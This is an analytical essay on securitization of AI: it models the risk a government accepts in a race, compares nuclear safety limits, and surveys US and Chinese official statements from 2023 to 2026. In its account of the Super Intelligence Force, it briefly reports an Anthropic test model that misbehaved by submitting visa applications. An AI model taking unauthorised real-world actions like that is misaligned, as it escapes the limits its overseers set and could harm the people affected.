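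How much a slowdown reduces the risk also depends on who else slows down. Gan's model covers three competing AI companies, not states, and takes its starting figures from a scenario. In that scenario, the racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a common rule on the pace of research cuts it to 4.1%. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls by much less. A government that slows down alone is in a similar position, and its p_s might be much higher than 1%. As the earlier example showed, a higher p_s raises the risk the government accepts even if officials score defeat the same way.

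If Aschenbrenner is right that the leading country would use part of its lead to work on alignment, a fast programme would start out risky but end up safer. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration wants to use a lead this way. The leading country would also have to reach that point without provoking a war.

The result depends most on the assumption that the government can only go fast or slowly. It might also be able to sign an agreement under which both sides stop. Suppose that such an agreement carried no risk of catastrophe, that an outcome in which nobody won scored 0.8, and that each country had an even chance of winning a race. A government that scored defeat at 0 would expect 0.5 from racing even with no risk of catastrophe, so it would sign. A government that scored defeat at 0.9 would expect 0.95 with no risk, and would race if the risk were below 15.8%.

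The fear of defeat makes a government accept more danger when the alternative to racing is a unilateral slowdown, but less when the alternative is an agreement that rules out defeat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models such agreements and treats defeat and catastrophe as equally bad. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic, because states "would likely prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". It also notes that correcting the assumption could make breaking the agreement more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low.

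Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call the contest a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that nobody races and will race only if it expects the other to. If they are right, the effect of treating AI as a matter of national survival depends heavily on whether each government can check what the other is doing, which emergency secrecy makes harder.

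Finally, the formula assumes that somebody does the calculation. No minister is known to have written down a value for L, and people may weigh gains and losses less dispassionately than the formula assumes. It is mainly useful for working out what officials must believe if they knowingly run a given risk, and it doesn't apply to dangers they are unaware of.

### Danger that nobody has weighed

According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. But *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that he had also approved an experimental reactor in Chicago without telling the university's president, who he thought would have had to say no.

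Checks reduce danger only if someone competent looks for a flaw and finds it, the news reaches a person who can stop the project, and that person is willing to stop it. Emergency measures can cause any of these steps to fail.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI system has a fatal flaw, and that three independent reviews each have a 70% chance of catching it. The flaw gets past all three only 2.7% of the time, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.27%. That chance rises to 0.9% with two reviews and 3% with one. A government that accepts a risk of up to 1% would refuse to go ahead if it knew the chance was 3%. But it may go ahead because it still believes the 0.27% it calculated before the reviews were dropped.

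When a programme is secret, outside scientists, journalists and most legislators do not know enough about it to criticise it. Katzke and Futerman expect that a state racing to superintelligence would work quickly and in secret, and so without public input. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would reduce public debate about the risks and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

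The reviewers who remain are also less independent. If they all work for the same organisation and see the same selected data, they will tend to miss the same flaws. In the extreme case, three reviews catch no more flaws than one. The chance of catastrophe is then 3% instead of 0.27%, even though three teams have officially approved the system.

A waived test produces no result, so officials have no bad news to hide and a later inquiry has nothing to find. Officials may keep using an old estimate of the danger or treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. A waiver can be a deliberate choice to accept more risk, but only if the person who signs it has some idea of what the test might have found.

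Deadlines leave the tests in place but change how people see them. When a project has no fixed end date, a failed test is a reason to wait and fix the problem. But officials who believe that a rival will win unless the system is ready by the spring see the same test as an obstacle to the country's safety. Managers then have reasons to shorten the test, run it too late for the result to matter, or explain away a failure. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that a race reduces the time available for alignment research and diverts money and people from it.

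Secrecy also makes it harder to check the claim that there is an emergency, as Max argued. Checking would be hard even without secrecy, because software, unlike missiles, gives governments little to count. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI race narrative with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated a foreign threat. They note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, though they accept that some people who warn about China are sincere.

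An exaggerated threat also raises the risk a government accepts. The government in the earlier example scores defeat at 0.5. If officials wrongly convince it that going slowly would leave it with a 30% chance of winning instead of 50%, the risk it accepts rises from 17.5% to 28.5%. It has weighed the danger carefully, but with a false number that nobody outside could correct.

These measures do not always make a programme more dangerous. Secrecy can stop a rival or a terrorist group from stealing a powerful model. A government can give security clearances to outside experts, who may then see more than they would in a public review. A waiver may remove a test that never caught anything, and an emergency can bring money and staff that improve the remaining tests. The danger depends on whether the programme still has somebody who knows enough to find a flaw and has the power to halt the project.

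In practice, it is often hard to tell whether a government has knowingly accepted a risk or failed to examine it. A government that knowingly accepts a danger should have a record of the estimated risk and of who approved it. When outsiders find no such record, they cannot easily tell whether it is secret or was never made. Any official order to move faster, such as the Pentagon's January 2026 memo on AI, raises the same problem, because officials may have issued it after weighing the risks or to avoid weighing them.

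### Limits from nuclear safety

One safeguard against both problems is to agree in advance on how much danger is too much. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments did this for nuclear power in the middle of the Cold War but have failed to do it for AI. They say companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with looser limits of their own and justify these by pointing to an arms race with China.

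Their main example is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to develop the atomic bomb and became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr did not doubt that the arms race was real, but he still proposed limits in numbers. The upper limit for nuclear power was about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. The design target was one in 100 million. (Khlaaf and Myers West also give the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is ten times higher, so one of the two figures must be a slip.)

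Starr also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure the danger, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to tolerate. He saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when experts made that decision themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies are now in this position, since they both measure the risks of their products and decide which are acceptable.

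A rough comparison shows how far apart the two ways of thinking are. If an extinction risk of 4.0% were spread evenly over ten years, each person would face a 0.4% chance of death each year, 40 times Starr's upper limit. On the same basis, the 38.1% in the table would be about 380 times the limit, and even the slow option in the example, at 1%, would be ten times the limit. Starr's limit was for deaths among people living with a power station, and most people would want a stricter one for an event that could kill everybody at once.

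Khlaaf and Myers West also describe the levels engineers use to grade safety systems such as automatic shutdowns. At the lowest level, the system may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail between 0.001% and 0.01% of the time. These figures describe the failure of one layer of protection, not the chance of a disaster, so they can't be compared directly with an accepted risk of 4.0%. They do show how a safety claim can include a number that somebody can check.

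By comparison, the safety policies of AI companies are vague. Engineers traditionally set a limit on acceptable risk first, then make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets that limit for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set the limit itself. Other companies promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but do not define the term or state a probability.

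*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 0% on whether it expressed risk tolerance even partly as a probability. The framework instead referred to threats to national security and to public safety risks "at scale".

Khlaaf and Myers West find the same shift within the American military. The Defense Department set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. They say the group looked at what the models could do in general and did not apply the military's established procedures for testing whether a system is safe for a given task. A new unit designed for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then took over, and few details about its methods are public. Khlaaf and Myers West add that companies' secrecy about how they build their models overlaps with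 the military's classification of how it uses them.

The paper gives no measured failure rates for AI in military use to compare with the nuclear figures, so it shows that clear limits are missing but not how far AI systems fall short of such limits. It does not separate the effect of arms-race arguments from that of ordinary commercial pressure, which would also lead companies to prefer vague promises. It is mainly about present-day models in tasks such as choosing targets. Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risk from AI "speculative" and count talk of it among the causes of weaker limits.

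Their view of AI safety advocates is too sweeping. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI as a matter of national security, but it recommends that governments keep the accepted risk of losing control near Compton's three in a million. That is far stricter than anything in the table above.

Estimating the danger is a harder problem. Nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves and calculate how often they would fail together. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control, so an official limit of one in a million might rest on a guess. A government in a hurry could choose the guess that allowed it to proceed. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that if nobody can estimate how often a system will fail, the military should not rely on it. This argument is strong when the choice is whether to put a chatbot into a weapons system, but weaker when officials believe a rival will build the system anyway,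 because refusing to build it would not remove the danger.

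## What have US officials said about AI and national survival since 2023?

Since 2023, American officials have repeatedly claimed that the country must move fast to win the AI race, but they have said much less about why losing would be terrible. Most speak of leadership, dominance or an edge without explaining what would happen to a country that lost it.

The table lists the main official texts in chronological order. The last column shows whether the speaker mentioned a catastrophic danger, such as biological weapons or loss of control.

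| Text and speaker | What needs protection | Named threat | Measure requested | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (Biden) | The public, workers, national security | Misuse, unsafe systems | Safety tests, reports from developers | Yes |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 (Biden) | The American technological lead, democratic norms | Strategic competitors, misuse, accidents | Faster government use of AI, counter-espionage, voluntary tests | Yes |
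| Recommendation to Congress, November 2024 (US-China Economic and Security Review Commission) | The American lead | China | A Manhattan Project-style programme | No |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 (Trump) | American AI dominance | Biden's rules | Removing those rules, a new plan | No |
| Paris speech, February 2025 (Vance) | American industry, national security | Authoritarian regimes, excessive regulation | Light regulation, no partnerships with such regimes | Played down |
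| AI Action Plan, July 2025 (White House) | American AI dominance | Rivals, above all China | Fewer rules, more data centres, evaluations | In part |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 (Trump) | American supremacy in AI | Adversaries, state laws | Lawsuits against states, conditions on funding | No |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 (Trump) | Computer networks, AI dominance | Cyberattacks, theft of technology | Cyber defence, voluntary access to new models | Cyberattacks only |
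| Remarks and post, September 2026 (Trump) | The American lead | China, critics at home | No new controls | Dismissed |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 (Trump, Clayton) | The American lead, Americans' interests | Foreign rivals, AI-enabled attacks | A 120-day study, incident reporting | In part |

### Biden: stay ahead and keep testing

Biden's October 2023 order treated AI mainly as a set of dangers for agencies to manage, as the code counts by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells showed. But it also drew on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Biden used the act as a check on developers of the most powerful models, requiring them to report their safety tests to the government.

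A year later, rivalry had become the main concern. In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), Biden told his agencies that a government slow to use AI "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". He wrote that losing the technological edge would greatly harm national security and weaken human rights and democratic norms around the world. In his statement of policy, he named no country and also warned that AI without sufficient protections could cause unintended harm. He put the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, in charge of voluntary tests of companies' models before release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their own.

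Biden argued that this caution served the national interest because good testing would help the United States keep its lead. Most of the published measures were routine administration. Agencies had to write studies within 180 days, plan computing facilities and speed up visas for skilled foreigners, whose entry the memorandum made a national security priority. A classified annex dealt with adversaries' use of AI, so outsiders could not judge the whole argument.

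The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the boldest request of the Biden years in November 2024, when it called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The comparison was much of its argument. The original project was a secret wartime effort to build a weapon before Nazi Germany could, so anyone who proposes another implies that the country faces a similar danger.

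### 2025: the language of dominance

Trump rescinded Biden's order on taking office. Within days he issued Executive Order 14179, which aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In a fact sheet, the White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told foreign leaders and executives that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies, spying and surveillance, and he warned allies against partnering with them. He also said that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He argued that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". An industry can be a referent object, but Vance did not say that any country's survival depended on it.

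The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and its introduction calls it "our roadmap to victory". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the removal of regulations but also model evaluations, national security assessments, biosecurity and research on interpretability (how models reach their outputs). An official who expected the country to perish unless it moved at full speed would have had little reason to keep these other measures.

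In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for scientific discovery. His order described the country as being in a decisive race, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. The following month he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), also known as Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws. It declares that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. But its detailed complaints don't depend on competition with China. Trump argues that start-ups struggle to comply with 50 sets of rules, and that states such as Colorado push companies to build ideological bias into their models.

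### The Regulation Sacrifice and the companies

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, studies how such language is used to argue against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He thinks this view has dominated AI policy since 2022 and rests on three assumptions.

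Abiri disputes the assumption that a lead in AI will last. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards for speed gets only a brief advantage. He also disputes the assumption that rules slow companies down a great deal. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Finally, he disputes the assumption that speed without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. He argues that deregulation helps foreign propagandists and hackers in the near term, later puts biological weapons within reach of small groups, and in the long run leads governments to deploy systems that nobody can control.

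Officials could take a narrow lead as a reason to hurry, which weakens the reply about shrinking gaps. That reply also would not persuade someone like Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a year or two would be enough if it came at the right moment. Much of the research behind the claim that regulation can help innovation is about pollution rules, and its findings may not apply to AI. Few officials hold the view in the extreme form that Abiri defines. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to adopt "European-style regulations". He was claiming that the drawbacks of such rules are too great, which is a much weaker claim than that no reduction in risk could ever be worth a delay.

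Abiri is more convincing on the companies. In early 2025 the White House asked for comments for its Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state rules might undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google described a "global AI competition" and wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported strengthening American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Amazon wrote that open markets were best for national security.

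Each company used the language of national security to support something it already had a commercial reason to want. Technology firms had argued this way before anyone was racing to build AGI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The White House had already announced dominance as its goal, and Google welcomed that goal in its submission, using the president's own words. The companies adopted the government's security language in their submissions, but this is poor evidence that they believed the nation's survival was at stake.

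### 2026: "Whoever wins AI wins"

Officials also began to address a more specific danger, cyberattacks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding flaws in computer code that hackers could have used it to break into sensitive systems. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and tells the National Security Agency to decide, with the help of a classified test, which models need special handling. It also says that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and rules out compulsory licences.

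That August, Trump told the news site Punchbowl that "whoever wins AI just wins" and that the United States could not let China beat it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Calls AI 'Bigger Than Oil' In the Race Against China* summarises the interview, in which he also said that if America did not have cryptocurrency, China would. Since he made much the same case for both, he was probably talking about markets and prestige at least some of the time.

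He repeated the line on 13 September at his golf resort in Ireland, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (Associated Press, 2026), a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said they were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument, but unlike Trump he explained how a leading country could use part of its lead to work on safety.

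Trump went further the next day in a Truth Social post, which Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and told "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

That month he also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies, and the rules for using them stay the same. One therefore cannot infer from it whether officials expect machines that far surpass human minds. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* quotes an Air Force official as saying that super intelligence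 was for everyone and depended on "how you're going to use it in your everyday job".

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, meant to keep the United States ahead of other countries in AI and make sure that all Americans benefit. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton, a corporate lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also sit on the force, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

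Clayton's sentence is the closest any senior official has come to the calculation in the previous section. He counted coming second as a danger in itself, but did not say what would happen to a country that came second or how that danger compared with the danger of moving too fast. He had already rejected a pause on 30 September, when he told the television channel CNBC that "super intelligence is a national security issue" and argued that other countries would carry on. The force did not commission a study of the risks until 15 October.

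Clayton spoke about AI less urgently in the rest of the CNBC interview. He compared it with aviation, where the government had promoted the industry and its safety together, and said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms from AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter calls for action against AI threats without overregulation.

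The Super Intelligence Force, whose purpose is to keep America ahead of its rivals, has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), that period began with the first official meeting on 15 October, so the report is due in mid-February 2027. The members adopted the charter and asked the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and what they called "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws, but they warned companies that late reports of incidents "will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an American system, an Anthropic test model that had misbehaved by submitting visa applications.

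Clayton spoke about foreign rivals again the next day, naming Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. He said "we need to stay ahead of them", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. He also said the country had to "lead responsibly". The science advisers who will write the risk study work under David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser. In September, Sacks responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it.

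A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October set up a task force to protect America's leadership in AI from "compromise" by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office, and the office's head, Cameron Stanley, promised "decisive military superiority across every domain".

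Officials took a calmer tone in early December. Members of the force met the companies that had signed the White House accord, a voluntary safety agreement, and set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the officials also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries bearing on cryptography, the codes that keep data secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

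### Which statements are securitizing moves?

Most of the American texts are not securitizing moves, because they do not present anything as a threat to survival. A country can lose its lead or dominance and still survive. Executive Order 14179, the Action Plan and the Justice Department memorandum mention national security, but they use the ordinary language of competition. The order on state laws is a borderline case, because it refers to adversaries and supremacy but relies mostly on commercial and ideological complaints. Biden's 2023 order and much of the June 2026 order are risk-based.

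Biden's memorandum comes closer to treating AI as a matter of national survival, saying that losing the lead would damage democracy worldwide. But Biden asked agencies for studies, tests and visas, which is how governments respond to serious problems that don't threaten their survival.

The Review Commission's recommendation is a securitizing move, at least by implication, because it names an adversary and asks for a crash programme on a wartime model. The commission still proposed going through the normal legislative process, asking Congress to pass a law and provide the money.

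Trump's post of 14 September is also a securitizing move, although it never mentions survival. He tells readers that the winner takes everything, that China benefits from dissent, and that critics may be traitors. He then offers his own judgement in place of rules, which is the special right that Wæver thought officials claim when they say "security". The slogan "Whoever wins AI wins" is weaker on its own, because it could mean that the loser will be conquered or that it will be poorer, and Trump has not said which.

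Clayton's remarks are harder to classify. He called AI a national security issue and rejected a pause on that ground, but proposed to handle it as the government had handled aeroplanes. A critic could answer that leaders seldom use the word "survival" even when they mean it, and that the public can learn more from the decision to put an intelligence chief in charge of AI than from his choice of words. The Paris School would agree, because it holds that the classified tests and the reporting system that the force is building could turn AI into a security matter without any speech about survival.

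### Who accepted the claim?

Presidents can issue executive orders without persuading the public. The audience that matters is the officials who carry out the orders, and they work for the president making the claim. The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so its work isn't evidence that anyone else accepts his view of the AI race. Cases where the president needed someone else's consent are better evidence.

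The clearest test came in Congress, where the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill in May 2025. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many senators believed in the race but had other reasons to object to the ban, including states' rights. At a hearing that same May, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said that "we want to win against China". By the 1998 standard, the securitizing move failed because senators accepted the competition but not the exceptional measure.

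Abiri calls the security argument "nearly irresistible", which is hard to reconcile with a 99 to 1 defeat. He could respond that Congress has not passed strong rules of its own either, and the Associated Press notes that even narrow attempts have failed over the years. But lawmakers can fail to regulate because of lobbying, disagreement or lack of time, without believing that the nation is in mortal danger.

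In September 2026, House leaders were still calling both for limits on AI and for staying ahead of China. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat, and that nobody needed to panic. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat, called for immediate action to slow AI development.

After the Senate's refusal, Trump tried another way to limit state AI laws. His December 2025 order set up a task force to sue states over those laws and made some federal funds, including money for broadband, depend on compliance, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Such an order cannot strike down a state law by itself, so the courts become the audience. A judge would mainly have to decide whether the Constitution or a federal statute overrides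 the state's rule. The race with China might influence the argument, but it would not settle that question.

Voters have encountered the AI race mainly through data centres. Trump has defended the centres as essential to beating China and told Texas that opposing them was a mistake. Americans from both parties complain about lost farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. Many communities have tried to block construction, and politicians on both sides have distanced themselves from the projects. People can believe that the race matters and still not want a data centre next door, so this opposition is weak evidence of how they judge the threat from China. But it suggests that they are not willing to set aside their ordinary interests to meet that threat, as people tend to do in an emergency they believe is real.

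The companies were the most willing audience in 2025, but a year later they were divided. Sam Altman, whose company had warned of the Chinese Communist Party's plans for 2030, and Elon Musk both publicly agreed with Amodei that development should slow down. Townhall, a conservative site, replied that predictions of catastrophe bring AI executives headlines and influence over the rules they will have to follow. That is a fair reason for suspicion, and it applies equally to what the same executives said about China when they wanted fewer rules.

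## What have Chinese officials said about AI and national security since 2023?

Chinese officials often talk about AI and security, and they usually treat security as a condition for economic growth. In their published texts, they rarely claim that the country must win a race to survive. The dangers they name include dependence on foreign technology, disorder at home and AI that people cannot control. Some of this language predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

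### Fear of falling behind

Jinghan Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, studied how Chinese officials talked about AI and concluded that the central government was securitizing it. He argued that the government did so to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public.

Even a one-party state needs to persuade people, because a national plan achieves little unless cities spend money on it and companies build things. In a later book, Zeng described Chinese AI policy as largely bottom-up, with local governments taking general cues from Beijing and writing their own strategies with local firms.

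Zeng thought two long-standing worries encouraged officials to use security language. The first was about falling behind in technology. Chinese leaders often recall the "century of humiliation", when foreign powers with better weapons defeated China and occupied parts of it. A common saying is that "those who fall behind get beaten". An essay in the magazine Asterisk traces the saying to a 1931 remark by Stalin, which Mao Zedong adapted in 1956, and calls it a cornerstone of high-level policy. The second worry was about regime security, meaning the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. Competition between the great powers pushed officials further toward security language.

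The saying resembles American warnings about losing the AI race, but it warns against staying weak, and a weak country can catch up. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks that coming second even once could be final. A Chinese official might therefore see lasting backwardness as a disaster and still have no reason to take great risks to be first.

Zeng's evidence is official language, so it does not show that anyone accepted the security claims. He thought the language helped to convince people inside China, but many of them had other reasons to agree. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, when central and local governments encouraged rapid growth with minimal regulation. In 2017, China accounted for 48% of the world's equity investment in AI. A mayor could join the boom for the tax revenue without believing the nation was in danger. Subsidies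 are also hardly an exceptional measure in China, which subsidises many industries. Zeng expected the security language to backfire by turning China inward and damaging its AI industry.

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT's success alarmed Chinese officials for two reasons. China seemed to be losing ground to the United States, and the technology threatened the Party's control over ideas. The government responded by regulating generative AI while building up China's own models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek later produced a strong model, Americans became worried too. Zeng describes this as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe.

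Fear of losing to the United States gives Chinese officials a reason to hurry, but they also fear what a chatbot might tell people, which is a reason to check it before release. The China Media Project (2024), which studies Chinese media, found an example of the output they fear when it got a model from the Chinese company iFLYTEK to produce false statements about the Tiananmen massacre. A government that fears for its own survival may therefore slow down its AI companies, a possibility that most accounts of the AI race leave out. But these checks look for forbidden content, so a model could pass all of them and still be dangerous in other ways.

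### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", as in a safe machine, and "security", as in national security. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) point out in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that when China's leader, Xi Jinping, uses the word about AI, he can mean that the technology works properly, that it does not harm its users, or that the state is secure, without having to say which.

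In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee promised to create a system for supervising AI *anquan*, which translators have to render as either "safety" or "security". The China Media Project translated the phrase as an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and Bloomberg (2024) as an "AI security supervision system". Both translations are correct, but an English reader might take the first to mean a testing agency and the second to mean a job for the intelligence services.

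Official English texts vary in the same way. In October 2023, the foreign ministry wrote that AI should become more "secure, reliable, controllable". In July 2025, the English version of a Chinese action plan on AI used "safety" in the same formula. Xi had used this formula in 2018, when he told Party leaders to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

This makes it hard to count words as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did with American texts. A researcher would first have to decide what the writer meant each time the word appeared, and the writer may have meant both. The surrounding words help, since "controllable" suggests a concern with the technology itself, while a mention of foreign suppression suggests a concern with rivals.

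The Party also defines security broadly. In 2014, Xi set out the "holistic national security concept", which covered eleven fields, including politics, the military, the economy, culture, technology and the environment. Later official lists are longer and include AI. The concept treats political security, meaning above all the Party's leadership and the socialist system, as the foundation of the rest.

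An American official who calls something a national security issue usually wants to move it out of ordinary politics. Chinese officials already apply this label to so many issues that applying it to AI doesn't signal an emergency. But the Chinese government can censor debate or direct companies without announcing that the nation is in danger. Vuori's work suggests that measures that would be extraordinary in the United States may be routine in China. Calm language is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials are handling AI through ordinary politics.

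Chinese officials also tend to mention security and development together. Xi said in 2015 that "security is the guarantee of development, and development is the purpose of security", as Qiao-Franco and van Beek note. Under Wæver's theory, a security claim is supposed to take priority over everything else. Xi's sentence gives neither goal priority, so officials can use it to support stricter rules or faster growth, depending on what the leadership wants. Qiao-Franco and van Beek found that the emphasis shifted from growth before 2019 to more concern about risk afterwards.

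### The main texts

The table applies the previous section's tests for American texts to Chinese ones. "Hinted at" means the speaker mentioned grave or unprecedented risks without describing a catastrophe.

| Text and speaker | What needs protection | Named threat | Measure requested | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 (Xi) | Humanity, national sovereignty, equal access to AI | Terrorists, foreign interference, exclusive groups of states | Tests based on risk, human control, a UN institution | Hinted at |
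| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 (Central Committee) | Public safety, national security | None specific to AI | A system to supervise AI safety or security | No |
| Study guide to the plenum, answer on supply chains (Party publishers) | Chinese industry | The United States and other Western countries | Chinese control of chips, software and machinery | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 (cybersecurity standards committee) | Users, state secrets, social order, ideology | Misuse, faulty models, blocked supplies, AI itself | Technical safeguards, labels, research | Yes |
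| Politburo study session, April 2025 (Xi) | Technological independence, orderly growth | Unspecified risks | National mobilization, laws, early warning | Hinted at |
| Global governance action plan, July 2025 (conference in Shanghai) | Humanity's benefits from AI | Unspecified risks | International cooperation | Hinted at |

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme of overseas investment, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's UN ambassador forwarded it to the secretary-general five days later. His covering note, the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), lists agenda items including international security and the treaty against biological weapons.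 The Initiative's audience was therefore mainly foreign governments.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) makes a mild version of the humanity-wide claim. It says that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity" and that AI should always remain under human control. It proposes sorting AI systems by level of risk and supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. Its framing is risk-based because it names no enemy of humanity and asks for nothing that would bypass normal rules.

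Several clauses of the Initiative also protect Chinese interests. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It does not mention the United States, but the description fits American limits on chip exports. Hobson and Corry warned that powerful states may present their own interests as humanity's, and a critic could accuse China of doing so here. But the developing countries at the forum may well have shared China's interest in easier access to AI.

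*Chinese Macrosecuritization* follows how Chinese leaders have long aligned themselves with security claims about humanity, civilization and nature, including in debates over nuclear weapons and climate change. Officials returned to the theme in July 2025 with an action plan on AI. *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as reproduced by Xinhua, opens by calling AI an "international public good" and states that countries can enjoy its benefits and keep it safe only by working together.

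### What officials tell people at home

At the Third Plenum, the Party's Central Committee met to set policy for the coming years. It put the promise to supervise AI *anquan* in the national security chapter of its decision, near measures on food, medicines and biological safety, as one would expect if officials see AI as a hazard to manage. The China Media Project reports that members of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, acknowledged in the months around the plenum that AI could be disastrous for humanity, but the decision contains no such warning.

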